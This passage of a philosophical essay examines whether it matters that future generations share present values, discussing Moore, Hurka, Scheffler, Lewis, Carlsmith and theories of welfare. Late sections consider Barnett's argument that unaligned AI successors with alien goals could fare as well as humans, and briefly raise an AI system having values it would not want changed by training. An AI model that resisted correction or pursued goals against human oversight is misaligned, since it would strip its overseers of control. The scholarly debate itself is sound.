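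Practices also need very few people, and small groups of devotees keep some of them alive. Most people today care nothing for chess. If chess players want the game to last, as Scheffler's account of valuing suggests, they have to hope that some people will care about it in future, but a few thousand would be plenty. Players who value chess for the hard thinking, rather than being attached to chess itself, may not even need that, since they could accept another difficult game in its place.

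### Beauty that nobody sees

Philosophers disagree about whether beauty is good if no one is there to value it. Sidgwick thought that, on reflection, nothing outside human beings seems good apart from some relation to consciousness. He believed that no one would think it rational to make nature beautiful if no human being could ever contemplate it. He thought that people who call beauty objective usually mean that one standard of beauty is valid for all minds, not that beauty exists apart from any mind. He allowed that people may devote themselves to making beautiful things without considering who will look at them, but he held that it is reasonable to seek beauty only so far as it contributes to happiness or to the excellence of human life.

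Moore quotes this passage in *Hedonism*, an earlier chapter of *Principia Ethica*, and replies that he does think it rational. He asks the reader to imagine a world as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in exquisite proportion, and then the ugliest world possible, "simply one heap of filth". No one has ever lived in either world or ever could, so nobody will enjoy the one or be disgusted by the other. Moore still thinks it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could do nothing better with our efforts. He admits that nobody is likely to face this choice, and that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it to enjoy it. But Sidgwick had made a universal claim, so a single exception is enough to refute it.

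The example is less decisive than Moore hoped, because readers may bring their own enjoyment and disgust to it, as they do with the unloved forest. Moore himself soon conceded, in *The Ideal*, that the value of unseen beauty is "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he implicitly abandoned the view that unseen beauty has even this small value in his *Ethics* of 1912.

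By then he had come to think that the value lay in appreciating beauty, a whole with several parts. One must be aware of the beautiful qualities and feel an emotion that suits them. Hearing Beethoven's Fifth Symphony without feeling anything would be worth little, as would feeling the emotion it arouses without hearing the notes. In the best cases, one also correctly believes that the beautiful thing exists. *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of the book, states the general principle that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Being conscious of something does not always have much value, and an unseen beautiful object has little, but consciousness of a beautiful object has a great deal.

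In the encyclopedia entry's notation, *a* is the moderate value of the admiring contemplation by itself, *b* is the very small or zero value of the beautiful object by itself, and *c* is the extra value that arises when someone contemplates a beautiful object that really exists. The total is *a* + *b* + *c*. If descendants keep the paintings but lose all interest in them, only *b* remains. If they lose the paintings but go on imagining equally beautiful ones, only *a* remains. Since *a* is larger than *b*, losing the interest is worse than losing the paintings. For someone who values beauty as Moore did, then, drift in values can destroy most of what matters about a gallery even if the paintings survive.

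Raz's position lies between Sidgwick's and Moore's original one. Raz thinks that the value of many things remains unrealised until someone engages with them, though he does not say that nothing has value without valuers. His examples include a good fruit that nobody eats, a novel that nobody will ever read and a painting that nobody will ever see. Harcourt explains that Raz distinguishes engaging with valuable things, which is optional, from respecting them, which is required. Descendants who guarded the galleries but never went in would respect the pictures but leave their value unrealised.

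However, unrealised value is a poor measure of the loss from value drift. Raz points out that a wonderful friendship that never comes about is not wasted in the way an unread novel is, because only things that exist can go unfulfilled. A future in which no one ever made a friend could therefore contain no unrealised value, yet most people now would probably think it worse than a future with full libraries and no readers, which would contain a great deal.

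Appreciation needs somebody who notices beautiful qualities and responds to them. A visitor to Venice can do this without believing that beauty in general is important, or that Venice is worth what it costs to maintain. But the visitor's taste has to overlap with ours. Moore says that admiring qualities that are really ugly has little or no value and is usually a positive evil, and by our current standards a passion for astroturf might be an error of this kind. But he also thought that anything a considerable number of people find beautiful probably has some beautiful quality, and that disagreements about beauty come mostly from attending to different qualities. If this is right, astroturf enthusiasts may have noticed something in a well-laid pitch the rest of us have never looked for, and the change in taste loses less value than it seems to.

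### The worth of loving what is good

Hurka's account gives attitudes a value of their own even where the good does not need a valuer. It starts with a list of basic goods and evils, for example pleasure and knowledge as goods, and pain and false belief as evils. It then adds four rules:

- Loving a good for its own sake is good.
- Hating an evil for its own sake is good.
- Loving an evil for its own sake is evil.
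- Hating a good for its own sake is evil.

The account is recursive, meaning its rules apply to their own results. If Ann's pleasure is good, it is good that Ben is glad of it, and also good that Carla admires Ben for being glad. Hurka defended the account at length in *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001) and finds earlier versions in Moore and several of his contemporaries.

If forests are good for their own sake, then loving them is also good, and a future in which nobody loves them is worse in that respect even if every tree survives. The account therefore implies that there is some value of sharing, meaning that it is good, by the standard of our present values, for descendants to hold those values, apart from the worth of the things valued. An anti-realist has to accept this only if present people do value such attitudes. They probably do value benevolence. According to a review in Notre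 Dame Philosophical Reviews of Hurka's later book, *The Best Things in Life*, he suggests that most of us would choose to create a benevolent world over one without benevolence. It is less obvious what people would say about two worlds with equally healthy forests, only one of which contained forest lovers.

Hurka (2014) argues in *Value Theory* that a virtuous attitude always has less value than its particular object. Compassion for someone's pain is good, but it cannot be as good as the pain is bad, because then pain with compassion would be no worse than neither. Likewise, having a vicious impulse and being ashamed of it cannot be better than never having had the impulse. An attitude can still outweigh some *other* good. If an attitude can be worth up to half as much as its object, then virtuously pursuing ten units of pleasure for another person could add five units of value to one's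 own life, which is more than one unit of pleasure for oneself would add.

Suppose a forest is worth 10 and loving it is worth 5. The total is 15 for a loved forest, 10 for an unloved forest, and 5 for a vanished forest that someone still longs for. Losing only the forest therefore lowers the total by 10, while losing only the love lowers it by 5. If Hurka is right, people who value forests for their own sake should mind losing the forest more than losing the love for it.

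This sum includes only one person who loves the forest. If we add up everyone's attitudes, three people's love of the forest comes to 15, and a whole nation ceasing to love the forest would be far worse than losing the forest itself. But adding up attitudes would also make a pain worth having if enough people felt compassion for it, which is the kind of result Hurka's argument was meant to exclude. Someone who accepts the argument therefore has good reason to limit the combined value of everyone's attitudes to a thing to less than the value of the thing itself. With that limit, losing all the love is still less bad than losing the forest.

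A more serious objection is that Hurka's argument for the principle is about evils and has no obvious counterpart for goods, since a good thing together with love of it is better than neither, however much the love is worth. Beauty is also a counterexample on Moore's later view, because appreciating a beautiful thing is worth far more than the thing itself. A defender of the principle can reply that if unseen beauty is worth nothing, appreciation is a basic good and not a response to some other good. The principle would then imply only that loving people's appreciation of beauty is worth less than the appreciation. This reply seems fair, but it limits how far the principle applies to drift, because we can use it to compare the loss of an object with the loss of an attitude only once we know that the object has worth of its own, and that is in dispute for beauty.

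Other critics think that Hurka ranks virtue too low. Hastings Rashdall and W. D. Ross, who held accounts similar to Hurka's, thought virtue the greatest intrinsic good. *Virtue is a Great Moral Good* defends an Aristotelian view on which the value of virtue differs from that of states of affairs and is in some sense greater. If they are right, a future without kindness might be worse than one with much more pain. Few people would say the same about a future without enthusiasm for forests, so this objection matters mainly for attitudes towards other people.

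Hurka's principle is useful for friendship if we distinguish two attitudes. Friends' care for each other is part of their friendship, so the friendship can't exist without it. Valuing friendship as such is a separate attitude towards the friendship. If our descendants have friends but don't value friendship as such, they lack only this second attitude, which by Hurka's principle is worth less than the friendships they have.

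### How much has to be shared

Some goods exist only where people have the right attitudes, so descendants without those attitudes will, by definition, bring about less of what we value highly. This applies only to value drift that removes those attitudes. If people stopped caring about one another's welfare, friendship and kindness would disappear, and by our present values that would be a grave loss whatever else they achieved. For these goods, descendants must therefore share our values, specifically our concern for other people. If beauty counts only when someone appreciates it, some of them must also have tastes that overlap with ours.

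The other cases support much less. Chess needs only a few enthusiasts, and the loss of faith is a loss only according to the values of some people alive today. None of these goods requires everyone to hold all our values or rank them as we do. A society that played other games, thought little of friendship in the abstract and had no interest in forests could still be full of friends who were kind to each other.

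## Wanting one's values to be handed on

Some people want later generations to love forests even if the forests would be just as safe without that love. Imagine a woman who has spent her life protecting a wood and hopes her grandchildren will care about it as she does. She would be glad to learn that the wood will outlive them, but a little sad if the only reason was that the ground is too wet to build on. Unlike a friendship, the wood can exist without anyone's love, but she wants her love of it to continue in someone else.

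If most people have wishes like hers about every value they hold, then all value drift involves some loss, judged by present values, even when descendants keep everything in perfect order. Scheffler's work offers two explanations of why people might have such wishes: the urge to preserve things and the hope of being at home in the future.

### Custodians and traditions

For Scheffler, valuing something involves believing that it is valuable, being open to certain emotions, such as distress when it is damaged, and treating facts about it as reasons to act. People normally see reasons to preserve what they value, but they can't act on those reasons after they die. So they write wills and join traditions, which Scheffler describes as practices meant to ensure that what people value survives beyond a single lifetime. Members of a tradition can think of themselves as custodians, and of their successors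 as people who will share their values.

But members of a tradition may want a wood, a language or a style of music to last, and want successors to value it only so that they will look after it. Shared values are then just a means, and permanently wet ground would protect the wood just as well. The argument supports treating shared values as more than a means only when the thing to be preserved consists partly of attitudes, as a religious tradition does.

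Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, also doubts that valuing a thing always involves wanting to preserve it. Someone can value childhood without wanting to remain a child, and a person who says "I value this, but I don't want to preserve it" doesn't seem to misunderstand the word "value". Cholbi finds it more plausible that wanting to preserve a thing involves valuing it, since it would be odd to want to preserve something one saw no value in. He also describes people who regard traditions purely as vehicles for passing on activities, so that a tradition is worth exactly what the activity is worth. They would presumably not mind if descendants did the same worthwhile things without remembering that they had inherited them.

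Scheffler's later work suggests a better argument for handing on values. In the 2015 lectures that led to his book *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he takes up G. A. Cohen's view that all sane people are biased in favour of valuable things that already exist. Suppose you could either add something worth 5 to the world without destroying anything, or add something worth 10 by destroying an existing thing worth 5. The net gain is the same, but Cohen would choose the first option. People might be attached to their existing values in this way. If descendants replaced the love of forests with another love that we thought equally fine, we would still have lost the one we were attached to. Scheffler holds that attachment requires acquaintance, so on his view we couldn't yet be attached to the replacement.

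Many people probably do feel this way about some of their values, such as the faith of their parents. But Scheffler does not conclude that we should want values to stay the same. Human beings have always developed new ways of living, so he thinks caring about humanity's future includes wanting this open-ended creativity to continue. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, likewise bases our concern for humanity's fate on attachment rather than on our contribution to its future. We can remain attached to humanity even if its tastes change greatly, just as parents can remain attached to a child whose tastes change.

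### Being at home in the future

Few people hope to outlive everyone they love. Scheffler suggests that this is partly because we find it easier to imagine ourselves in a future with people who remember us. Such a future resembles a party we had to leave early, rather than a room full of strangers. Groups can provide this comfort for longer than friends can. A woman who expects her church or nation to survive, along with the commitments that unite it, can think that she would still be socially at home if she came back.

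This explanation does support a wish for shared values that is separate from concern for the things valued. Suppose the woman who protected the wood could return in three hundred years and found the trees healthy, but met nobody who cared about them or about anything else she cares about. She would be a stranger there despite the healthy trees.

Scheffler's argument doesn't support a wish that everyone should share all our values. His examples are family, friends and particular communities, and a guest can feel at home at a party where she knows only a few people. He speaks of successors who share "some of the commitments that matter most to us". The sharing doesn't have to last forever, either. Scheffler observes that people want humanity to survive for a long and indefinite time after them, but don't insist that it be immortal. If each generation felt at home with the next few, values could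 change completely over a thousand years without depriving anyone of the connection they wanted.

Some people may not want this connection. Cholbi argues that Scheffler has in mind people who see their lives as stories, which successors with the same values can help complete. The philosopher Galen Strawson contrasts such people with "Episodics", who have little sense that the self they are now was there in the distant past or will be there in the distant future. Episodics have no story for anyone to complete, but they can still hope that humanity lasts, because more time may allow more of what is valuable. Cholbi knew of no systematic research on how common the two outlooks are.

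Cholbi also finds it "strangely egoistic" to want later generations to exist so that they can complete one's own story. An anti-realist need not think this wish is a mistake, since people can care about themselves as well as about forests. But even people who have it may not want it to count for much when they rank whole futures. Someone who leaves a party early may like the thought that his friends will remember him, but he would hardly want them to play his favourite records all night for him.

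### Whether our horror at extinction is about shared values

Scheffler's best-known examples concern the end of humanity. In one, an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. In another, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, human beings have become infertile and the last generation is growing old. Scheffler conjectures that people in the infertile world would lose confidence in much of what they do, including cancer research and perhaps eating an excellent meal. One possible explanation is that they need successors who will carry on their values.

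Scheffler considers this explanation in a footnote. If all that matters is the survival of people who share our values, nonhuman persons with those values "might do just as well", and human beings without them would be no help. He accepts neither conclusion. He thinks most of us do hope later generations will share our most important values, but that it also matters to us that human beings survive, even though their values will change in ways we can't foresee and sometimes wouldn't welcome. A new species with our values might be some consolation. So even for Scheffler, shared values are only one of several things we want from the future.

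Extinction is also a poor test of how strong this wish is, for a reason given in *Valuing the “Afterlife”* (Hiller 2023), which criticises Scheffler's claim that the existence of future people matters more to us than our own survival. In the infertile world, everyone alive will die and nobody will replace them, so people may be despairing at the combination. Hiller compares this to crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Having both kinds of fruit is worth 110, having only the oranges is worth 100, and having neither is worth 0. This doesn't show that the oranges are worth ten times as much as the apples, because if the traveller had lost the oranges first, the apples could have seemed worth ten times as much as the oranges.

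Forests might survive human extinction, but human happiness, friendship and knowledge would all end, along with everyone who shared our values. So we can't judge from our horror at extinction how much we would mind if our descendants kept those other goods but didn't share our values.

Shiffrin (2013), in *Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?*, a comment on Scheffler's lectures, comes closer to isolating the sharing of values. She suggests that doomsday dismays us more because all valuing and acting on reasons would end than because our particular projects would. Some valuable things ought to end, and values can change. Losing old values to new ones may be hard, but she doesn't find it dispiriting in the way that doomsday is. She is troubled that valuable things would disappear "for no reason or for bad reasons". She also finds doomsday more troubling than a future in which every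 human being has died but another rational species comes after us and appreciates what we valued and why.

People can appreciate why someone valued a thing without valuing it themselves. A historian may understand why monks prized silence but have no wish for it. Descendants could therefore satisfy Shiffrin even if their values had drifted far from ours, provided that they kept our books and read them with sympathy. An astroturf enthusiast might read an old poem about a wood and see what the poet loved in it, but still prefer astroturf.

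Shiffrin's remark about bad reasons suggests that people may care how values change, not only whether they do. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, draws a related distinction when asking which future beings should count as human. People who want to conserve existing things of value will naturally look for successors who resemble us in mind and body. Others may want good values to govern the future, whether or not those values resemble ours. They could accept successors who had become very strange "for the right reasons".

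Mogensen says that our present values are no doubt badly mistaken in various ways. An anti-realist, who thinks there is no independent standard for values to match, can take this to mean that we would give some of them up if we knew more or thought for longer. They might regret drift caused by propaganda or forgetting but accept drift caused by learning, even if both led to the same values. Their wish is about how values change, and descendants could fulfil it without sharing our present values.

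### From wanting to go on caring to wanting others to care

Another argument for the wish starts from how people hold values within their own lives. Scheffler thinks our values are ours partly because we are committed to their persistence, although they may change anyway. He contrasts people who have values with Harry Frankfurt's "wanton", who acts on whatever desires he has and doesn't care about evaluating them. On this view, a violinist who values music both expects to care about it next year and is committed to doing so. She would presumably see indifference as a kind of failure.

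A violinist's love of music doesn't imply that she wants other people to care about it. According to Scheffler, values help stabilise our lives and express our understanding of ourselves as creatures who persist through time. The violinist's own love of music can do this for her, but a stranger's in the year 2300 can't. If being committed to a value always included wanting everyone to hold it, she would already be unhappy about most of her contemporaries.

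Some commitments do extend to other people. Someone who hates cruelty wants nobody to be cruel, now or later, and perhaps not only for the victims' sake. Many people would be disturbed by a peaceful society whose members longed to torture one another and held back only out of fear of the police. But that is because hatred of cruelty is partly about what people are like, whereas a love of the violin is mainly about music. So the argument has to be made separately for each value, and it will probably succeed for many moral values and fail for most personal enthusiasms.

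### What research on concern for the future measures

How many people want their values to last is an empirical question. Scheffler says that when he writes about what "we" feel, he means himself and anyone who shares his attitudes, however many they are. Hiller urges philosophers to consult the social sciences and points to two bodies of research. In the first, most environmental economists and psychologists who study the subject think people give the goods of future generations much less weight than present goods, though some evidence suggests that people discount delayed goods within their own generation in a similar way. The second is about "generativity", a concern for later generations that the psychologist Erik Erikson described in 1950. He thought it deepens with age in the right conditions, partly because people want to leave an enduring legacy.

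Research on discounting provides little evidence about whether people want their descendants to share their values. People who accept more climate change in return for cheap flights are trading later people's welfare for their own convenience, but they might still care a great deal about whether their great-grandchildren are religious. Research on generativity is more relevant, because people who want to leave a legacy may want their values to be part of it. But a legacy can also be a hospital, which later patients can use whether or not they share its founder's values.

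A direct test would describe two futures with the same forests, the same knowledge and equally happy people. The people would care about forests and knowledge in only one of the futures. Participants would say which future they preferred and how much they would give up to get it. It would be hard to stop them from assuming that people who don't care about forests will end up with fewer of them. If they assumed this, their answers would partly measure their concern for the forests themselves.

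People might clearly prefer something without valuing it on reflection. Hiller discusses a story in which Abraham Lincoln stops his coach to rescue some struggling pigs and then says he did it for his own peace of mind. The philosopher Joel Feinberg replied that the pigs' distress would not have bothered Lincoln unless he already cared about them. Hiller thinks we need to know more, because if Lincoln would gladly have taken a pill to get rid of his feelings for pigs, then on some theories he didn't value their welfare. On these theories, we value what we want ourselves to care about. The same could be true of the wish for shared values. A father may be hurt that his daughter has left his church and also wish he could stop minding. On these theories, he wants her to share his faith but does not value her sharing it.

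### Letting descendants choose for themselves

Some people think it would be wrong to fix the values of later generations. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the Christian writer C. S. Lewis imagined an age that could use eugenics and scientific education to make its descendants whatever it pleased. The descendants would have wonderful machines, but the earlier generation would already have decided how they would use them. Lewis called the few people in charge the "conditioners". He wrote that teachers in the past taught children as grown birds teach young birds to fly, passing on a moral law that the teachers also had to obey. The conditioners would treat people as a poultry-keeper treats young birds, "making them thus or thus" for purposes unknown to the birds.

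For Lewis, the difference between teaching and conditioning depends on whether the teacher believes in an objective moral law, which Lewis called the Tao. A Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for his country is teaching him if he believes it, and conditioning him if he only finds it useful for his son to believe it. This is awkward for anti-realists who want to hand on their values, because they can sincerely love what they teach their children to love and still, by Lewis's standard, be conditioning them.

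The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who leans towards anti-realism, answers Lewis in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He points out that even if shaping people's values would be tyranny without the Tao, that is no evidence that the Tao exists. He also thinks Lewis fails to separate changing a person's values from affecting which people will exist. Suppose you can create either Alice, who wants as many paperclips as possible, or Bob, who loves joy and beauty and is glad to be alive. Choosing Bob is very different from breaking into Alice's house while she sleeps and altering her brain to make her like Bob. The operation would violate values Alice already has, whereas Bob had none before he existed. Carlsmith notes that most of our influence on distant generations is over which people will exist.

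Carlsmith also doesn't think that being chosen for his values makes Bob less free. Bob still reasons and acts on what he loves. His brain and circumstances could have been exactly the same if he had come about by chance, and then nobody would call him a slave.

This seems right, but as Carlsmith recognises, it doesn't make every influence acceptable. A dictator who peopled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself would still look like a tyrant. Children are a harder case, because a small child already exists but has no settled values to consult, so parents can't avoid shaping the child's values. Carlsmith raises a similar problem about artificial minds. Current training methods repeatedly adjust an existing system, which might at some stage have values of its own and not want them changed, even if developers think of themselves as creating Bob. He thinks consent, understanding, the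 freedom to refuse and the method used all matter. He is happy for people to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by rewiring his brain.

People with such scruples may still want their values to last. A mother can refuse to indoctrinate her son and be delighted when he comes to love what she loves. She objects to the method but would still prefer that he share her values. Rini's worry that later people might resent our interference is also about method.

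Other people do not want their own values repeated. People who value autonomy may want descendants to work out for themselves what to care about, without minding what they decide. Someone who values tolerance may want room for many ways of life, including some he would find dull. A curious person may go further and want values to change, since ten thousand years of people who care about exactly what we care about might seem like a library with endless copies of one good book. Some people also hope that some of their values will end with them. A man brought up to care intensely about family honour may live by it and still hope his children will be free of it.

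But autonomy, toleration and curiosity are also values, so people who hold them may want at least these to last. Often it would be enough for descendants to think for themselves, even if they didn't value independent thought. But suppose they thought for themselves and freely decided to hand all further decisions to a priesthood. Someone who values autonomy might regret this more than any change in taste. She would then want descendants to share this value, even though she didn't mind whether they shared most of her others.

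Descendants also might not choose more freely if we tried not to influence them. Carlsmith points out that their values would then come from chance, natural selection and the side effects of what we do, or from other people more willing to influence them. Someone who values autonomy may see no reason to prefer any of these to a good upbringing.

### The value of sharing as a separate term

We can keep the wish for shared values apart from everything else by writing the worth of a future *x*, by present lights, as a sum:

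W(*x*) = O(*x*) + S(*x*)

Here O(*x*) is the worth of the objects of present values, such as forests, happiness and friendships. S(*x*) is the value added or taken away by descendants sharing our values when the objects stay the same. If descendants' love of forests makes them better foresters, the extra trees count in O. The affection that is part of friendship also counts in O. S includes the wish to be at home in the future, attachment to our existing values, and whatever worth there is in loving good things, as on Hurka's account.

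Hiller's fruit example gives a reason for caution about adding up values in this way, because the worth of sharing values may depend on what happens to the things valued. The woman who protected the wood might want her grandchildren to love it only if it is still there, since otherwise their love would be mostly grief. If she gives that love a worth of 3 when the wood survives and −1 when it does not, no single figure for S can represent both cases. She has to compare futures in which the wood survives separately from those in which it does not.

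Within either group, S may still contain several parts, because people can want some of their values to last and not others. Let *h*ᵢ be the proportion of descendants who hold value *i*, and let *s*ᵢ be the worth that a present person places on all of them holding it. Then, as a rough approximation,

S = *s*₁*h*₁ + *s*₂*h*₂ + *s*₃*h*₃ + …

It is rough because someone who only wants some part of the future to feel like home may be satisfied with a few thousand like-minded people, and a million more would then add nothing.

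Suppose a chess player gives 3 to descendants' loving forests, 0 to their loving chess and −2 to their caring about family honour, and that the forests survive in any case. If all descendants hold all three values, S is 1. If they lose only their love of forests, S falls to −2. If they lose only their love of chess, it stays at 1. If they lose only their concern for family honour, it rises to 3, and the chess player would consider the drift an improvement even though nothing else has changed.

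## Welfare, beauty and knowledge among people who care about other things

The chess player could take for granted that the forests survived, because anyone can check whether a forest is still standing. It is harder to check whether descendants fare well, live among beautiful things or know a great deal, because people mean different things by welfare, beauty and knowledge. So O, the worth of the objects of present values, depends partly on how present people would describe what they care about.

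Imagine a society of road builders. They work fourteen hours a day laying and mending roads, usually do it well, and go home content. Most of the roads carry hardly any traffic, because almost everyone is busy building. The road builders think pleasure is unimportant and never go to a gallery or a concert. Nobody forces them to live like this, and they bring up their children to do the same.

### Three theories of welfare

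The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines welfare, or well-being, as what is ultimately good for a person. The now-standard classification of theories of welfare comes from Parfit and has three categories. On hedonistic theories, the best thing for people is whatever makes their lives happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is whatever best fulfils their desires throughout their lives. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whatever they want. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against this classification. The road builders may have a different theory of welfare or none, but when we judge their future by present values, we use the theory that belongs to those values.

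The road builders do very well on the desire theory, since they want roads and have them. *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013) points out that the desire theory gives the condition under which something is good for a person, but no list of good things. The theory therefore gives no reason to rank opera above roads. On the version Van Weelden prefers, everything good for a person could lie outside that person's mind, so the road builders' good might consist entirely of roads and not include their contentment. If a flood destroyed a remote road and nobody found out, they would be slightly worse off without feeling any different.

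Desire theorists still have to decide which desires count when desires change. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve imagines Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school and become a successful banker with a banker's values. Voorhoeve scores a life by the gamble someone would accept in exchange for it. As an artist, Paul would swap his present life only for a gamble with at least an 80 per cent chance of the best life he can imagine, and otherwise the worst, so his present life scores 0.8. By the same preferences, the banker's life scores 0.3. But once Paul is a banker, he thinks he has the best life possible, so by his new preferences it scores 1.

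If we judge each life by the preferences Paul has while living it, business school raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1, although as an artist he would hate the prospect. If we judge both lives by his preferences as an artist, business school lowers his welfare to 0.3, and we have to count him as badly off when he is a contented banker who has given up those standards. Voorhoeve thinks both results count heavily against measuring welfare by satisfied preferences.

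This problem seems less serious for descendants. Paul the artist has a stake in what Paul the banker is like because it is his own life. The road builders had no earlier selves who objected to roads. We might wish they had other desires, but that wish is about their values, so it belongs in S, the value of sharing. It would be odd to say that they fare badly because we are disappointed in them.

Calling the road builders "content" can mean that they approve of their lives when they think about them, or that their days feel good, and only the second matters to a hedonist. If their days do feel good, it doesn't matter that they attach no importance to this, since someone can enjoy a warm bath while thinking about something else and not caring about the enjoyment.

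However, people who are indifferent to pleasure may not notice when it disappears. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from the book *Superintelligence*, considers an economy of emulations, which are digital copies of human minds, working as efficiently as possible. People today rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, but Bostrom thinks we can infer little from this about emulations, because their owners could adjust their moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. How the workers felt would then depend on which mood made them most productive, and Bostrom says nobody knows which that would be. It might be joyful eagerness, in which case their world could be close to paradise, or it might be a sullen or anxious determination to avoid mistakes.

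The desire theory and hedonism can therefore disagree completely about the same future. Suppose the road builders were anxious all day but wanted only roads and didn't mind the anxiety. Their welfare would be high on the desire theory and very low on hedonism. Neither theory requires them to share our values, but hedonism requires them to have pleasant experiences, which an aim such as building roads doesn't guarantee.

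*Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (Rice, 2013) gives loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure as examples of goods on the objective list. The road builders have achieved a great deal. They probably have some autonomy, since nobody forces them to build, though a child who has never heard of any other life has less of it. Their contentment includes some pleasure, which is good for them on this theory even though they don't care about it. Working fourteen hours a day on the roads leaves them little time for families and friends. On the whole they do moderately well, and they would do worse if we added the enjoyment of art to the list.

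Many philosophers object that nothing can be good for people if they are indifferent to it. If so, goods that the road builders don't care about can't benefit them. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, replies that every theory of well-being must allow people to be alienated from their own interests. The remote road fits this reply, since on the desire theory its loss is bad for the road builders even though it makes no impression on them. Even so, someone who thinks that a concert does nothing for a bored listener can keep the list by replacing music with enjoyed music. Descendants would then have to enjoy music to benefit from it.

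Voorhoeve also recommends a list, but for a different reason. If no way of counting preferences fully respects people whose values change, a public standard of welfare might do better to use goods that people with very different values can recognise. Voorhoeve suggests job satisfaction, success in one's main endeavours, life with family and friends, health, leisure and wealth, along with whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want to have. The road builders do badly on leisure but well on job satisfaction and success. Voorhoeve chose broad categories so that artists and bankers could both do well, and as a side effect, people with much stranger values can do well too.

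### Barnett on successors with unfamiliar goals

If beings can fare well whatever they want, artificial successors with peculiar goals might fare well too. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett (2024) argues that unaligned AIs, meaning those that do not share human preferences, could do as well as humans by the standards of total utilitarianism. On this view, the best future is the one with the most welfare, whoever has it. Barnett imagines a civilisation of conscious paperclip makers who get satisfaction from making more paperclips. He does not think their desire for a paperclip is clearly less worthy than a person's desire for a luxury watch, and satisfying either could make a conscious being better off.

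Barnett's main worry about this argument is that the successors might not be conscious, in which case a hedonist would give their civilisation no value. He thinks that sophisticated minds will probably be conscious whatever their goals. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, and their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness has arguably evolved more than once. Most theories of consciousness also explain it by how a mind processes information, and machines could process information the same way.

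This is some evidence, but octopuses and humans both evolved in bodies that could be hurt, and AI systems could have a very different history. Bostrom suggests pleasure and pain might not be the most effective way to motivate a complex artificial agent, which could act on an explicit representation of its goals instead. Competition might then produce workers that feel nothing. Qureshi and Wiblin say in their introduction to an interview with Mogensen recorded in December 2025 that we could be badly mistaken about what it would take for an AI to matter morally. This uncertainty may matter less on the desire theory, and Barnett thinks a preference utilitarian shouldn't care much whether an agent is conscious.

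Another objection is that beings with human values would deliberately create happy lives, while beings with other values would not. Barnett doubts that humans would do much of this. Few people are total utilitarians, and when humans create large numbers of conscious animals, they usually do so to eat them. Most people would also rather leave wild land alone than cover it with data centres full of happy minds. He expects people who control obedient AIs to spend most of their resources on themselves and their families. Whether the AIs working for them were conscious would then depend mainly on which kind of AI was most efficient, as it would if unaligned AIs were in charge.

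In the discussion that followed, Barnett added that humans might remain few and become very rich, while unaligned AIs might be far more numerous and consume less each. The AIs could then have more welfare in total. A trillion AIs with a welfare of 2 each have a total of two trillion, twice the total for ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each. A commenter, Ryan, doubted that there would be more AIs, since this depends on what they want. Ryan also thought that current training methods would probably give AIs preferences about outcomes in the world rather than about their own experiences. Such an AI might fill a galaxy with paperclips without creating any beings who could enjoy them.

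Ryan's main objection was that nearly all the value in a utilitarian future would come from people who set out to create it. A computer designed to run the best possible experiences could produce far more welfare than the same computer running a worker who happens to enjoy the job. If 10 per cent of people wanted to use computers in this way, while the others competed for status by buying fancy plots of land or the best-looking stars, the 10 per cent could buy most of the computing power cheaply. A reader of Barnett's later essay *A reflection on the posts I have written* similarly argued that most future well-being would exist in "hedonium", meaning whatever arrangement of matter produces well-being most efficiently, and that the feelings of the AIs that built it would hardly matter.

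Barnett replied to Ryan that happiness counts the same whether someone produces it selfishly or for others, so AIs that gave themselves intense happiness would do just as well. Barnett is right about the worth of each experience, but he doesn't answer Ryan's point about quantity. People who only want to be happy themselves have no reason to create billions of others. But Ryan's objection depends on a forecast that somebody will want to create happy lives on an enormous scale and will have the resources to do it.

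Another commenter, Rohin, offered a simple model. Suppose that there are a million possible sets of values that use humanity's moral concepts, and that one of them is Rohin's. Humans hold a thousand of these, including Rohin's, and AIs that share human values give each of the thousand equal weight. Rohin's values then get a weight of 1/1,000. Unaligned AIs hold some number *n* of the million, drawn at random. The chance that Rohin's values are among them is *n*/1,000,000, and if they are, they get a weight of 1/*n*. Their expected weight is therefore

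(*n*/1,000,000) × (1/*n*) = 1/1,000,000,

which is a thousand times less.

Barnett asked whether the same worry would apply to future generations of humans, whose values we don't know either. Rohin was less worried about them because they will have much more in common with people today, though he agreed that it would be bad if they came to glory in war and slavery. More importantly here, the model measures how much successors care about Rohin's values but leaves out how far they realise them. The road builders give no weight to welfare, yet they have plenty of it according to the desire theory. So the model supports Ryan's view if nearly everything good comes from deliberate effort, but it does not establish that this is the case.

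Barnett's own premises also limit his argument. If few people are total utilitarians, a future could do well by utilitarian standards and still do badly by the values people hold today. Barnett doesn't deny this. In the later essay he says that it would be a "devastating tragedy" if every human died, and insists only that the loss would not be astronomical if a flourishing AI civilisation carried on. So successors with strange goals need not be a disaster for people who care about welfare wherever it occurs, but people who care mainly about their families, their country or humanity will not find them much of a substitute.

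### What it means for the future to be beautiful

Someone who hopes that the future will be beautiful may want whoever is there to enjoy looking at things, or she may want the things *we* find beautiful to be there, with somebody to appreciate them. She doesn't have to choose between these hopes as long as tastes stay the same.

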